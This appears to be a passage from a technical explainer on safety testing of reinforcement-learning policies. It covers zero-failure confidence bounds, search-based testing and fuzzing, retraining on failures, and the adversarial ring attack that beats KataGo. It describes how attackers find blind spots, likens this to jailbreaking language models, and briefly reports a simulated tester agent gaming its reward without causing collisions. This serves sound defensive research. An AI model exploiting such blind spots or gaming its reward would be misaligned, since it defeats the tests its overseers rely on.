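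If a filter may stay on in operation, the policy also needs testing with the filter on, because a filter can make it less safe. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes small drones that had learned to keep apart through manoeuvres lasting several steps. A filter that looked only one step ahead disrupted these manoeuvres, and at one setting the drones were less safe with the filter than without it.

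### What zero failures can show

If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
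| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,800 | 0.17% |

ConstrainedZero's policy head had no failures in 100 aircraft episodes, which is too few to confirm its 1% target. The distilled policies with local sensing had no failures in 1,800 episodes, but these covered six settings, so the 0.17% upper bound applies to the average failure rate across settings. If all the risk were in one setting, that setting's failure rate could still be 1%.

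A test of 300 episodes is just long enough to confirm a failure rate below 1%, and only if the policy never fails during the test. Many good policies are rejected as a result, and one that fails in 0.2% of episodes has only a 55% chance of passing. With 1,000 episodes, the tester can accept up to four failures and still confirm the limit, and the same policy passes about 95% of the time.

Testing on more episodes does not make up for having few training runs. If three runs all produce safe policies, the same calculation with n = 3 shows that up to 63% of future runs could still produce unsafe ones. The bound is therefore much better evidence about the tested policies than about the training method.

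The bound also requires fresh episodes. If a designer repairs the policy after every failure and repeats the same 300 episodes until all of them pass, the test episodes have become training data, and zero failures in the final run no longer supports a 1% limit on the failure rate.

### Using search to find failures

Ordinary episodes are an inefficient way to study rare dangers. Suppose a policy reaches a certain kind of dangerous state in 2% of episodes and fails in 10% of those. On average, 1,000 ordinary episodes would contain two such failures, while 100 tests that start in the dangerous state would contain ten. To get the failure rate in operation, the tester multiplies the 10% by how often the policy reaches the state.

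Search can find these starting states. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, use a depth-first search, which follows one line of actions as far as it can and backs up when it reaches an unsafe state:

1. Try actions from the starting state until one sequence reaches the goal. In a random environment, repeat each action often enough to see its possible outcomes. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 0.1, 22 repetitions give a 90% chance of seeing it.
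2. Keep the successful route, and mark every state on it where the search had to back out of another branch. These are the boundary states, where a safe continuation exists but a wrong action can make harm unavoidable.
3. Replay the route up to a boundary state, then let the policy act for a fixed number of steps.
4. Count a failure if the policy reaches an unsafe state within those steps. Repeat each test, because the outcome may be random.

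The simplest set of tests starts at the boundary states. A second set also starts a few steps before and after them on the successful route. The third goes back k steps from each boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before the policy takes over. With five actions and k = 2, that makes 25 tests per boundary state. Tests that always end before the policy can act are invalid.

Tappler and colleagues tested agents trained to play Super Mario Bros. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of the simplest tests, while one with more actions failed about 38%. The agents did best at the early boundary states, which they had explored most in training. Tests that started slightly off the boundary also revealed failures at two places where the simplest tests found none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, while training took several days on a computing cluster.

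Agents with higher rewards usually failed less often, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure rate. But among agents with little training, the safest one earned the lowest reward.

The tests cover only states near one successful route. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that this route may not pass near every hazard in a complex environment. The trained policy may also take a different route and never reach the tested states.

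Fuzzing tests a policy in more situations by generating many varied test cases. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing programs with random testing. On a task where a two-legged robot walks over rough ground, the best program, MDPFuzz, found 11,945 different crashes in 12 hours. Random testing found 8,026, more than any of the other four programs. The programs rarely found crashes from the same starting conditions, so using several covers more of the possible failures.

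Kang and colleagues excluded impossible courses by counting a crash only if a separate, very reliable policy could complete the same course. A planner could replace that second policy. If the planner finds a safe path where the tested policy fails, that path is also a demonstration the policy can learn from.

Automated testers can also waste effort or give misleading results. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) trained a simulated pedestrian to cause collisions with a mobile robot, and it usually found more collisions than random sampling. But in some cases the pedestrian learned to collect reward by repeatedly stepping close to the robot and moving away, without ever causing a collision. *DreamTest* (2026) warns that failures recorded during training may no longer occur, and that a search started from known failures may find the same ones again. It therefore reruns every case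 on the final policy and counts only new failures.

### Retraining on the failures

A designer can start new training episodes in the states where tests failed. The policy then practises escaping from danger, which the shielded Snake agents had little chance to do. Where a planner is available, it can also label these states with safe actions, as in DAgger. Since one run yields only a few failures, *RoboCoEvo* (2026) generates more failures by slightly changing the failed scenes in a simulator.

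Counterexample-guided repair repeatedly searches for a starting state from which the policy breaks the safety requirement and adds that state to a list. After each search, training changes the policy until it meets the requirement from every state on the list. Checking each change by simulation can be slow, so *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) proposes using a safety critic to estimate the result and repairing the critic along with the policy. The paper leaves experiments to future work.

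Penalties can discourage the failures directly. *RADIUM* (2024) describes a form of repair that amounts to

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ max( J(θ, φᵢ) − J\*, 0 ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

J(θ, φᵢ) is the cost that a policy with parameters θ incurs in failure case i, and J\* is the highest acceptable cost. A case stops contributing once its cost is acceptable. The last term, with weight λ, keeps the new parameters close to the original ones, θ₀.

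A large penalty does not always produce safe behaviour. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the penalty for losing a life may have been too small for their least safe Mario agent. *AeroRSI* (2026), which trains drones to follow spoken or written directions, avoids penalising the action that a repair replaces. That action is often only slightly worse than the repair and may be the right choice in many other states.

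Retraining can cause new failures, as Kang and colleagues found when they repaired the walking robot's policy. They combined 10,000 steps from crashes with 90,000 ordinary steps and sampled each crash step ten times as often, so crash steps made up about 53% of the training samples. The original policy had failed on 16 of the 1,000 random courses they kept as a separate test.

| Source of the crashes used in retraining | Change in crashes found by the same program | Failures on the 1,000 courses (16 before) | New failures among them |
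|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | 19 | 15 |

Every repair caused new failures. The QDFuzz repair, which was the most successful when judged by its own tests, appears to have fixed 12 of the 16 original failures but introduced 15 others, so the policy failed slightly more often overall. The differences in total failures are mostly too small to rank the methods.

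Whether a repair appeared to help sometimes depended on which program tested the policy. Random testing found 47.8% more crashes after the policy was retrained on crashes found by CureFuzz. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the number found by each of the six testing methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, and Kang and colleagues attribute the repair's success to the variety of those crashes. A designer should therefore choose varied failures for retraining and reserve at least one testing method for the final test.

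*AeroRSI* gives a likely reason for such side effects. Its repairs involve frequent turns, and a policy trained only on repairs starts turning unnecessarily. The method therefore also trains the policy to keep its current action in states that need no repair, and replays some repairs from the previous round.

### A blind spot shared by the network and its search

Comparing a policy with its planner cannot reveal a mistake that both make. KataGo, a superhuman open-source Go program trained by self-play like AlphaZero, is the clearest example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, or visits, per move. The attack still worked at up to 10 million visits per move, even though human amateurs can beat the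 attacker.

The attacker builds a group of stones that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own, and then captures the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late. A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, suggests that the network learned a simple local rule for judging whether stones are safe. Such a rule would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it.

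The network guides the search, which limits how much extra search can help. Suppose the network gives the saving move a probability of 0.1% and wrongly rates the positions after every possible move as equally safe. The search then divides its visits roughly in proportion to the network's probabilities, so the saving move gets about four of 4,096 visits, too few to find a capture many moves later. A network trained on this search would learn the same mistake.

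KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research project's website, reports that by May 2023 the network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original attacker. The policy itself had therefore learned to defend against this attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They also tried two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant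 points directly. The table shows how often new attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defence | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
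| Nine rounds | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds of retraining, KataGo with a modest amount of search lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But most of the new attacks that beat it were variations on the ring that human players find no harder to handle, so the network had not learned the general idea. The transformer also failed, which suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause.

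Finding failures by training attackers also took 18 times as much computation over the nine rounds as fixing them by training KataGo, which limited how many kinds of attack the network could learn from. Someone who needs only one successful attack has an easier task. The ring attack, which was trained separately, took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

A repaired policy therefore needs tests on new kinds of failure as well as new examples of the old ones. *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), a study of programs for Go and the board game Gomoku, reports these two results separately. A combined score could be high because the policy did well on the old kinds, even if it failed every test on the new ones.

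Current programs may still have this weakness. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said that even the strongest programs can lose to deliberately senseless play, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Ke gave no win rates, so the results of Tseng and colleagues are better evidence of how well retraining works.

Such a blind spot matters more when people are looking for it. A warehouse robot meets unusual situations mostly by chance, so a large random sample of realistic episodes gives a fair estimate of its risk. If people can gain by making a policy fail, as with jailbreaks of a language model, a low failure rate in random tests is weak evidence that the policy is safe. The designer should then also train new attackers against the repaired policy to measure how much effort a new attack takes.
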